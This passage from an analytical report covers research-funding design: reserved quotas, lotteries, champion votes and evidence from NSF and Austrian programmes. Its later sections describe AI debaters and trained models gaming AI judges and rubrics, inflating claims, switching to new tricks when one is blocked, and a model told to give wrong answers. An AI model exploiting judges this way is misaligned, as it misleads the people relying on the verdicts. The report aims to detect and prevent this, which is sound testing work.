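Relabelling also occurs outside laboratories. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied Chinese firms that reclassified other expenses as research, which could reduce their taxes. The firms' reported research spending therefore increased more than their actual research did.

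The formula subtracts *b* on the assumption that the quota becomes a ceiling. Once B has its own fund, the judge of the ordinary debate can say that B no longer needs other money and give A the 5 months that long-horizon work used to win there. If B kept those months, the gain would be 10 instead of 5. The laboratory could require the ordinary budget to keep providing at least 5 months for long-horizon work, but this might keep an old project alive just to meet the requirement. Alternatively, the judge could divide the ordinary budget without knowing which directions will receive reserved months, although this is difficult if the rules are public.

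An audit might also be worthwhile. If it used one of the reserved months and reduced relabelled work from 10 months to 5, the gain would rise from 5 to 9. If it reduced relabelled work by only one month, the laboratory would gain nothing.

Funders have rarely measured relabelling directly, but some have asked what would have happened without the grant. That is a different question, because a truly long-horizon project can still find money elsewhere. In the Austrian survey, over half of the funded projects wouldn't have gone ahead at all without the programme. Among unfunded applicants, 37% said they would drop the idea, 33% that they had reapplied or would reapply with it, and 31% that they would look for other funding, in some cases by making the project less risky or smaller. The NSF figures are less encouraging, with about 25% of grant-holders saying an extremely important reason for applying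 was that a review panel would find their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too much at odds with accepted views.

These are all self-reports, and someone who has just received a grant has a reason to call it essential. The laboratory's own records are more reliable, because they show how many months went to each project in the year before the quota and the year after. If A's team has the same people doing the same work under a new title, comparing the two years should reveal it.

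### Choosing projects within the quota

To choose among eligible projects, the laboratory could have a panel fund whatever most reviewers support, or give each reviewer a champion vote that can fund a project without anyone else's agreement. It could also hold a partial lottery, which is a random draw among projects that meet a minimum standard.

The best method depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 proposals for theoretical research, of which 10 are good, and the laboratory can fund 5. Three reviewers read each proposal. A reviewer supports a good proposal 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. In the first case below, the reviewers' errors are independent. In the second, two of the three never support theory.

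| Method | Good projects funded, independent reviewers | Good projects funded, two reviewers never support theory |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three reviewers agree | 2.2 | 0 |
| Draw among proposals with at least one supporter | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Draw among all 100 proposals | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The panel works best when its members have different blind spots, because their agreement is then informative. If most members share a bias against theory, the panel funds no theory. Support from one member is weaker evidence than support from a majority, but accepting it as enough allows some good proposals to be funded that a biased majority would reject. AI reviewers may be especially likely to need this protection, since different models often share preferences.

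The NSF programme is the closest thing to a large trial of champion votes, because one official could usually approve a grant alone. Officials made 4,972 awards worth $284 million. In the early 1990s, they funded an attempt to read DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, a method no refereed paper had yet proposed. The resulting paper was highly cited, and a research community formed around the idea.

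Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results. They considered this suspiciously high, since the US National Academies had suggested about 3% for high-risk research, and concluded that officials had still been too cautious. The 10% could also reflect a generous definition, as it relied partly on what grant-holders and officials said about their own projects. The study had no comparison group to show how ordinary grants would have scored.

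Champion votes also make favouritism easier. Most of the NSF awards followed a conversation between the official and the researcher, and 76% of the proposals submitted in 2005 succeeded, more than three times the rate for ordinary proposals. These conversations probably removed many unsuitable ideas early and, according to Wagner and Alexander, led to many of the most successful projects. But an official could also use them to help a friend. The laboratory could give each reviewer one champion vote a year, ban its use on projects in which the reviewer has a stake, and publish the reviewer's reasons. Publishing the reasons may discourage reviewers who fear criticism from using the vote.

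The Austrian programme combines a panel with a lottery. Two members of the funder's board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5 for its transformative potential and its approach. Proposals with an average of about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. Jurors can also volunteer to read a proposal with a lower average, and can ask to discuss proposals that fell below the cut-off. A lone supporter therefore has some influence but still has to persuade the rest of the jury. The jury funds the best proposals outright and puts others it considers worthy of funding into a pool. The board then draws a similar number of winners from the pool, using sealed letters.

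The jury doesn't seem to have avoided risk. Among applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those in the lottery and 40% of those rejected earlier. The first two groups had only 30 and 39 people, and successful applicants may remember their ideas as more daring than they were. Still, the results suggest that a panel clearly instructed to look for risky ideas can identify them.

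A fair lottery can't favour any type of applicant, but it does stop the jury's preferences from affecting which proposals in the pool win. If the jury would have picked the worthy projects that were easiest to assess, the draw gives the others an equal chance. The evaluation also claims that the lottery favoured applicants with more novel past research. Among the proposals it classed as lottery cases, those from applicants who had combined fields in unusual ways were more likely to win, while those from highly cited applicants were less likely. These differences must be due to chance or to how the analysis sorted the proposals.

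A lottery also reduces the reward for polish, because a debater gains nothing by exceeding the minimum standard. Debaters will instead put all their effort into reaching it, so reviewers have to check proposals near the cut-off especially carefully. As explained earlier, random funding can also encourage debaters to be honest about directions that would otherwise lose.

Applicants are less enthusiastic. In the Austrian survey, 81% of funded applicants but only 57% of unfunded ones found the lottery acceptable for this programme, and about half of each group associated it with a greater risk of funding low-quality projects. But Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that many of the evaluation's interviewees argued that highly competitive funding systems already contain "hidden randomness", for example from small differences between reviewers. Vingre adds that a lottery makes this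 uncertainty visible. That is a good reason to draw lots, but only among projects whose quality reviewers can't tell apart.

A laboratory with a small quota could let a panel fill most of the places, reserve one for a champion vote and draw lots to break ties. If the panel's choices all turned out to come from one field, the laboratory could fill more places by champion vote or by lot.

### Months that nobody uses

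In some years, few eligible projects will be good enough. If the laboratory insists on spending every reserved month, it will fund weak projects to fill the quota. Large funders have less of this problem. The Austrian programme had 1,135 applications to choose from and approved only 107, whereas a laboratory with five directions may have only two or three eligible projects.

A minimum standard solves this, but somebody must then decide what happens to the unused months. If they return to the ordinary budget, A's side gains whenever a long-horizon project fails the standard, so A's debater would attack every such project, however good. If the quota's managers keep the months, they may delay good projects to build up a reserve.

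Staff time creates another difficulty, because a researcher who does nothing in March can't work twice as much in April. The laboratory could lend unused months to ordinary work and repay them the following year. If 8 of the 20 months went unused, A could borrow them, and the next year's quota would be 28 months. A's side would have extra staff for a while but would gain no lasting advantage from blocking B. Repayment may disrupt a project that depends on the extra people, so the laboratory should lend staff only for short tasks.

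The debt should also have a limit. If most of the quota goes unused for two years, the reserved share may be too large, or the standard may be so strict that it excludes the work the quota was meant to support. The laboratory should find out which before it cancels the debt. In either case, it could help to give a few of the unused months to people who want to turn a vague idea into a proper proposal.

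### When a project must leave

Projects qualify for the quota because their main results are years away, so applicants have a reason to set distant deadlines. A team that promises a theory in ten years is more clearly eligible than one that promises it in three, and it can delay an unfavourable review for longer.

To prevent this, the laboratory can require every project to have an early milestone and a stopping rule, even if its main result is years away. But teams may then choose work that produces quick results, which would bring back the bias towards legible research. Milestones should therefore test whether the project has learned what it needed to learn, and a negative result should count if it settles a question. Some theories cannot be usefully tested for a long time. The laboratory could give those a fixed number of months and accept that it is relying on its judgment of the people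 involved.

Researchers shouldn't decide whether their own projects have failed. In the Austrian survey, 21% of grant-holders said that their project had involved a failure, such as a major hypothesis that the data didn't support. Another 45% were still working on theirs, so the figure among the rest was nearly 40%. Yet almost two-thirds of those who answered another question agreed that projects had produced valuable insights even where the original idea hadn't worked, and nobody disagreed. Vingre calls this "productive failure". A failed experiment may often lead to a new method or a better question, as she says, but if every failure counts as productive, no project ever has to end. As with a failed pilot, researchers can submit a useful by-product as a new proposal.

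Successful projects should leave the reserved share too. Once B can produce results that people can check within a normal review period, it no longer needs protection, and its months can go to something newer. Both funders designed their grants as a first step towards ordinary funding. Two-thirds of NSF's grant-holders used or planned to use their results in a regular proposal, and 73% of those known to have submitted one had won funding. The Austrian projects reported €47.5 million in further funding after the programme had invested €16.3 million. Some of these researchers would probably have won other grants without these programmes.

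B is at risk at the handover, because the ordinary judge may be as sceptical of it as before. The laboratory could let B keep some reserved months until it has been through one ordinary debate. If B loses that debate, it should leave the quota when those months run out. Otherwise the quota will slowly fill with old projects.

### Whether set-asides produce better research

Showing that these programmes fund unusual work is easier than showing that the work is better. Vingre and colleagues found that citations to papers from the Austrian funder's programme varied more than citations to papers from its ordinary projects, with a standard deviation of 3.01 compared with 2.45. A high-risk programme should have this wider spread because it should produce more failures and more great successes.

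But the unfunded applicants to the two programmes differed by almost as much, at 2.97 and 2.52. The evaluation treats this difference as unimportant because it wasn't statistically significant. The similar gaps suggest that much of the extra variation came from the kind of researcher who applied rather than from the funding.

The evidence that the money changed what people worked on is better. After the award, funded researchers combined fields in new ways more often than unfunded applicants did. They did no better or worse than holders of ordinary grants on average citations, patents or use in policy documents. Ke and colleagues summarise research on the European Research Council in which winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely to do risky work but had no such effect on advanced researchers. A quota may therefore achieve more if it supports people who haven't yet settled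 into a field.

Other reviews don't settle the matter. The OECD's *Effective policies to foster high-risk/high-reward research* (2021) draws on a survey of individual funding schemes, interviews and a workshop. The survey can show how funders design their schemes, but not what the same money would have achieved in an ordinary competition. An evaluation by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2021) found no significant difference in transformative potential between its Transformative Research Awards and another of its high-risk awards. The samples were small, and comparing two protected programmes provides little evidence about whether either should exist.

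### The case against quotas

A critic could argue that the laboratory should correct the judge's bias instead of working around it. Many of the NSF staff whom Wagner and Alexander interviewed thought ordinary review already made room for risk. If they are right, a quota moves people from better projects to worse ones. A member of the Austrian board made a similar point about the programme's choices: "We are not funding it because it is risky, but despite it being risky".

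Correcting the judge's bias would be preferable if the laboratory could tell when the correction had worked. Without an answer key, it can't measure the bias well enough to remove it, but it can limit the damage by reserving a minimum share for long-horizon work. If the judge improved and gave such work 15 months without a quota, a quota of 12.5 months would change nothing. The quota would also change nothing if an AI judge already overrated ambitious ideas, although such a judge would be a poor choice for selecting projects within it.

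A more serious objection is the loss if the quota is the wrong size. In the first table, reserving 20 months when long-horizon work deserves only 5 loses 9.4 units. The quota's supporters have to accept this risk, but they can reduce it by starting with 10 months, which would lose only 1.7 units in the same case, and by waiting for several years of the laboratory's results before changing the size.

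Critics may also point out that the people who run the quota can share the judge's bias. In Austria, board members from the same research communities as the applicants do the first screening, and the head of the international jury worried that they might recognise who wrote the anonymous proposals. Vingre and colleagues recommend a separate screening stage in which the screeners don't know who applied. To do this, the laboratory would have to find outsiders who understand B well enough to judge it, and a small field may have very few.

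A quota pays for a theorist's time but doesn't protect their career if they publish little. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway recommends that research institutions ensure tenure and promotion don't depend too heavily on publication counts. The Austrian programme instead handles the risk by not paying for doctoral students and by requiring project leaders to already have at least a half-time post at an Austrian research institution. The laboratory could likewise staff B with people whose jobs don't depend on its success, but this would exclude some of the younger researchers who might be most willing to try it.

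## Testing the rules against debaters trained to win

A laboratory would probably use several of these rules at once, and a debater can sometimes use one rule to get around another. Testing each rule alone would miss this.

### How the rules interact

With a reserved quota, an advocate may find it easier to show that a direction is eligible than that it is good. Direction B has to beat direction A in the ordinary debate, but within the quota it only has to meet a minimum standard. An advocate who wants to win will therefore talk about how distant B's results are and how few people work on it, which would be just as true of a hopeless theory. The organisers can prevent this by settling eligibility before the debate and telling the judge to give no further credit for it.

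A debater can meet most of the requirements of both the option-value form and the reasoning rubric with a detailed decision tree that uses invented probabilities, so a judge may reward the same invented numbers twice.

Experiments on training with rubrics suggest this would happen. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that gave credit for each item on a list that an answer satisfied. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical items that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A better judge kept the share between 15% and 21%, but the answers still became more complete and less accurate. Judges without the rubric preferred the model's answers from before training.

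In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. The laboratory's rubric has one such item, which asks for both a refuting result and a date. The judge should mark the two separately.

A quota can also make a project's stopping rule less likely to be enforced. When B's pilot fails in the ordinary budget, other teams want its months, but in the quota there may be no other eligible project to use them. On the earlier figures, if the quota raised the share of failed pilots that continue from 10% to 40%, the value of B's staged plan would fall from 2.4 months to −2.4.

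Some combinations of rules help. A debater might overstate how uncertain B's value is to make a pilot look more useful, but shrinkage works against this. In the earlier example, doubling the error in B's claim from 15 to 30 would weaken the case for a pilot, because B's adjusted value would fall from 7.5 to 5.7 while the remaining uncertainty would rise only from 4.7 to 4.9.

| Rule | What it rewards | What a win-seeking debater would do | Visible sign | Repair | What remains |
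|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open listing | Having more entries | Enter near-copies of one direction | Several entries would succeed or fail together | A neutral person merges duplicates | People disagree about what counts as a duplicate |
| Designated advocate | Winning for the assigned direction | Argue that it is neglected or eligible, and never concede | Few withdrawn claims and little said about merit | Settle eligibility first and reward concessions | False claims that the judge can't recognise |
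| Reasoning rubric | Completing every item | Fill each item with plausible detail | Judges without the rubric prefer other cases | Require the basic items but give no extra credit for them | Premises that nobody thought of |
| Option-value form | High probabilities and payoffs | Invent numbers and choose an easy milestone | Small changes in one number reverse the result | Show a range, and have an outsider check the milestone | Nobody can check the payoff for years |
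| Discounting large claims | A claim that is still high after the discount | Inflate the claim to compensate | Claims grow from one round to the next | Update the discount from past results | Few past projects to compare |
| Reserved quota | Being eligible | Relabel ordinary work, or set distant deadlines | The same staff do the same work under a new title, and projects rarely stop | Test eligibility, and require early milestones | Some theories have no useful early test |

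### Two errors to count

The rules exist to stop the judge from rejecting neglected options that deserved funding, but they can also lead the judge to fund speculative options that didn't deserve it. An option deserved funding if, given what people could have known at the time, it was worth more than the work it would have replaced, so a long shot that failed can still have deserved funding.

A rule tested only on good options will usually look successful, because almost anything that makes the judge more generous to speculative work will increase the share of good options it funds. A judge that funded every speculative option would get a perfect score on this test.

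For example, suppose a judge funds 20% of good neglected options and 5% of poor speculative ones, and a new rule raises these rates to 40% and 20%. Out of 100 options, of which 10 are good, the laboratory would on average fund 4 good options instead of 2, and 18 poor ones instead of 4.5. Because the rule adds 13.5 poor options for 2 good ones, it is worth having only if the gain from a good option is at least 6.75 times the loss from a poor one. If a good option brings a net gain of 40 months, the rule loses far more time than it gains when each poor option uses up 22 months, but it is worthwhile if the laboratory stops poor options after a two-month pilot.

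A lottery is a useful comparison because a rule that can't beat random selection adds no information. If the laboratory ignored the new rule and funded a quarter of the rejected options at random, it would also fund 40% of the good ones, along with about 29% of the poor ones.

Kenton and colleagues measured their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both errors. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. With equal numbers of good and poor options, the judge in this example would score 0.23 without the rule and 0.22 with it. The rule makes the judge more willing to fund speculative work, but no better at telling which of it is good.

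### Debates with planted options

Experimenters can measure both errors if they know which options are good, and the most direct way to know is to create them. The options could be small research projects that the experimenters have already carried out in secret. A test would have five steps:

1. A team with no part in writing the rules prepares each option in two versions. In the good version of a theory, the supporting data contain a pattern that holds in models of every size. In the poor version, the pattern disappears in the larger models. The two descriptions are equally long and ambitious.
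2. The debaters receive the data, and the judge receives whatever a judge would see in a real debate.
3. The experimenters randomly assign each version to a debate with the new rule or without it. No judge sees both versions of an option.
4. The judge chooses between the planted option and an ordinary, legible project. The experimenters count how many good and poor options win.
5. The experimenters reveal the pilot's result for each winner and hold a second debate about whether to continue. This shows whether the quota is protecting failed projects.

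The second step matters because the judge's access to information can change the result. Carro and colleagues note that debate beat consultancy in earlier experiments when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. A test that hides the data from the judge might therefore make the procedure look more effective than it would be in a laboratory where the judge can read everything.

Planting a weakness in the judge also helps to test whether the debaters were trained well enough to find one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives an AI judge known biases to study how they lead to reward hacking during training. The laboratory could instruct one judge to favour any case with a decision tree. If the debaters never discover this preference, their training was too weak, and their failure to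 exploit the other rules doesn't show that those rules are sound.

Planted options have two drawbacks. Debaters may learn the habits of the people who write the options, so each round needs new options and preferably new writers. The options must also be small enough for somebody to have finished them, which makes them easier to judge than a theory that would take ten years to develop.

### Replays of finished research

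Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggest using real research that finished after the date when a model's training data end, so that the experimenters know the outcome but the model doesn't. To replay a funding decision, they would collect only the proposals, notes and papers that existed on the day of the decision, hold the debate and compare the judge's choice with what happened.

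*IdeaScientist* used a similar design to test whether AI systems could propose the methods that researchers later published. The experimenters collected 14,977 papers from after a cutoff of 1 January 2026 and kept 277 for the final test. The systems received a problem and the difficulty it posed. They had no internet access and could search only a fixed collection of papers that excluded the one containing the answer.

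Restricting what a model can search doesn't remove what it has already learned, so its training must have ended before the results appeared. The experimenters can check for leaks by asking the debaters to predict each outcome without documents. If they do much better than chance, the replay isn't a fair test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker, older models allow more replays because more research has finished since their training cutoff. However, older models may also be less skilled at exploiting a rule.

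The laboratory should take its cases from its own records and include abandoned projects. Published papers mostly show what worked, and a measure like the one in *HindSight* treats an idea that nobody pursued as a failure. Even complete records can't show what a rejected project would have achieved.

Long-horizon work is the hardest to replay. Suppose a ten-year programme began in 2016 and succeeded this year. A model with a 2025 cutoff was trained on about nine years of its progress, so it can't debate the original decision as if it were 2016. Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether long shots were good bets. If 20 projects each had a 3% chance of success, there is a 54% chance that none succeeded. In that case, a replay that labelled each project by its outcome would count all 20 as poor bets. The experimenters should instead compare the total value of the projects the judge funded under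 each rule, but this requires many more cases than a laboratory is likely to have.

### Non-expert judges and expert scores

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest choosing tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, then testing whether a procedure brings non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. For research funding, several specialists would separately score a set of proposals, with plenty of time and access to the full technical material. Three groups of non-experts would then judge the same proposals, one without a debate, one after an ordinary debate, and one after a debate with the new rule. The experimenters would measure how often each group agreed with the specialists.

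This test can use current proposals, so it avoids the problem with training cutoffs. But it depends on the expert scores, and experts often disagree about proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. Any two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.24 on average. Members of the funding panels agreed more, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own.

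The two experts in *IdeaScientist* did better, at 0.56. They scored proposals from nine AI systems, and those proposals may have varied more in quality than the grant applications did.

Averaging more experts makes the standard more stable. If two experts' scores correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* experts should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Experts | Correlation between two experts | Correlation between two groups of three | Experts per group for a correlation of 0.8 |
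|---|---|---|---|
| UK grant reviewers | 0.24 | 0.49 | 13 |
| UK panel members | 0.38 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Experts in *IdeaScientist* | 0.56 | 0.79 | 4 |

Few laboratories could find 13 specialists in a neglected theory. Adding more experts would not remove a bias they share. If most of them prefer legible work, a larger group will agree more firmly that the laboratory should reject B, and a rule that helps B will appear to make non-experts judge worse. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that there is no gold standard for scoring proposals. A score may depend on whether the proposal fits the reviewer's beliefs, and earlier research found that reviewers are harsher on subjects they know well.

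It is better to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether the data support one of B's premises, than to keep only the proposals on which they agree. Keeping only those proposals would make the standard cleaner, but would probably remove the ones most like B. The results are better described as agreement with experts than as accuracy.

The experimenters should also compare the non-experts with a single expert, because even experts don't agree perfectly with each other. In the UK study, the best AI model's scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores at 0.19, close to the 0.24 correlation between reviewers. Yet when choosing between two applications, the model would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score only 57% to 61% of the time. It saw only two sections of each application, so it might have done better if it had seen all of them.

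### How many debates a test needs

To detect a change in the share of options funded from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each arm of the experiment (with the rule and without it) needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

debates. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a rise from 20% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80.

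| Change in the share funded | Debates needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Good options, 20% to 40% | 80 |
| Good options, 20% to 30% | 290 |
| Poor options, 5% to 20% | 70 |
| Poor options, 5% to 10% | 430 |

Those 80 debates must all involve good options. Measuring how often judges fund poor options takes a separate set of debates, so a test of one rule needs about 320 debates, with 80 of each kind in each arm. If the rule doubled the share of poor options funded from 5% to 10%, a test of this size would still detect the change only about 23% of the time. A report of no significant increase in poor options funded should therefore include how large an increase the test could have missed.

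Debates about the same option provide less information than debates about different ones. If the experimenters hold ten debates on each option and results for the same option correlate at 0.3, they need about 300 debates instead of 80. Mislabeled options also increase the number needed. If a fifth of the options that experts call good are really poor, and the rule helps only the truly good ones, the apparent rise shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16 and the test needs about 110 debates in each arm.

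### Why untrained debaters are too easy a test

The easiest test is to instruct an existing model to win the debate and see what it does. This probably understates the problem, because the model hasn't had a chance to learn which arguments the judge accepts. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, so testing it only at the start would have made it seem cooperative.

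Telling a model to cheat doesn't solve this. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, its output sometimes revealed the instruction, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With further training, it solved the problems despite the instruction, apparently because that was an easier way to win. This is encouraging for mathematics, but in a debate about B's prospects, arguing honestly may not be the easier way to win.

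Judges can become much less reliable as a model trains against them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with an AI judge's approval as the reward. In one case, the judge accepted 16% of wrong answers before training and 47% later. With a weaker judge, the figure rose from 27% to 86%. The models' accuracy on new problems didn't clearly improve in either case. Testing the judges only on the untrained models would have shown just the 16% and 27% error rates.

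Looking for the judge's weak spots in advance isn't enough either. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a model in training tends to exploit first the trick that earns the most rewards at the start, which depends on how often the model tries the trick as well as how often the judge accepts it. Suppose debaters exaggerate B's neglect in 1% of debates and the judge believes them 90% of the time, while they inflate its chance of success in 6% and the judge believes them 40% of the time. Exaggerating neglect then succeeds in 9 debates out of 1,000, and inflating the chance of success in 24. Debaters would probably learn to inflate the chance of success first, although a test of the judge alone would rank exaggerated neglect as the more serious weakness.

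In four runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject one trick by rule, and each time the model exploited another. The experiments used small models that had already seen the tricks in earlier training. Models that hadn't seen them exploited nothing within 300 steps. Training may therefore not always find a new weakness, but an added rule can lead a debater to switch tricks instead of becoming honest.

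Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a successful trick therefore stood out. B's advocate may be in a similar position. If its honest arguments seldom win, training will strongly reinforce the few dishonest ones that do.

### Adding one rule at a time

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. If either is not the case, the debate is unlikely to help. The laboratory can use the planted options to run this check before any training.

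The laboratory can then build up the rules in sequence:

1. Train a pair of debaters under the ordinary procedure, with no special rules.
2. Choose one rule, and decide in advance how many extra poor options would be acceptable for each extra good one.
3. Train new debaters from the same starting model, for the same length of time, with that rule in force.
4. Test the old and new debaters on the same new options, each under their own rules, and measure both errors.
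5. Keep the rule if it meets the standard set in the second step. Otherwise drop it, or repair it and train again, since a repair changes what wins.
6. Add the next rule to those already kept, and repeat.

Adding the rules one at a time is slower than adding them all at once, but it lets the laboratory tell which rule is responsible if more poor options start to win. An early rule may become useless or harmful once a later one is in force, so after adding the last rule, the laboratory should remove each rule in turn, retrain and see whether the results get worse.

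The debaters need enough training to find the weaknesses. A steady win rate doesn't prove that they have stopped learning, since two debaters can improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by matching saved versions of each player against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. After about 40% of the training, the later versions no longer had a consistent advantage. The laboratory can use the same check, and should repeat each training run several times because runs can progress at different speeds. In one of Wang's setups, one run took 51 steps to reach a level of judge exploitation that another had not reached after 150.

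During training, the laboratory can watch for exploitation without knowing the right answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that scores the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. The gap is only a warning sign, because the stronger judge can also be wrong.

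Training takes so many verdicts that the judge will have to be an AI, but the final test should use whoever will make the real decisions. If the final judges are people, some tricks that worked on the AI judge may fail. The debaters will also have had no practice at finding weaknesses particular to people, so a good result with human judges may not last once the debaters start learning from human verdicts.

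At 320 debates per rule, testing four rules would take 1,280 debates before any repairs or removals. If people spent half an hour judging each one, they would need 640 hours. The laboratory could reduce those hours by using AI judges to reject rules that clearly fail and saving the human judges for those that pass. If it can't afford to train debaters, it could have an untrained model write many versions of each argument and submit the one that a copy of the judge rates highest. This would reveal some of the judge's weaknesses, but not the strategies that debaters develop over many rounds against each other.

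Rules that pass may also need testing again when the models change. Kenton and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse when the judge is weaker than the debaters, so every new debater would be a reason to retest. In Wang's experiments, the judge's own ability seemed to matter more than the gap between judge and debater, but 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to settle the question. Until it is settled, the laboratory should retest after replacing either the judge or a debater.
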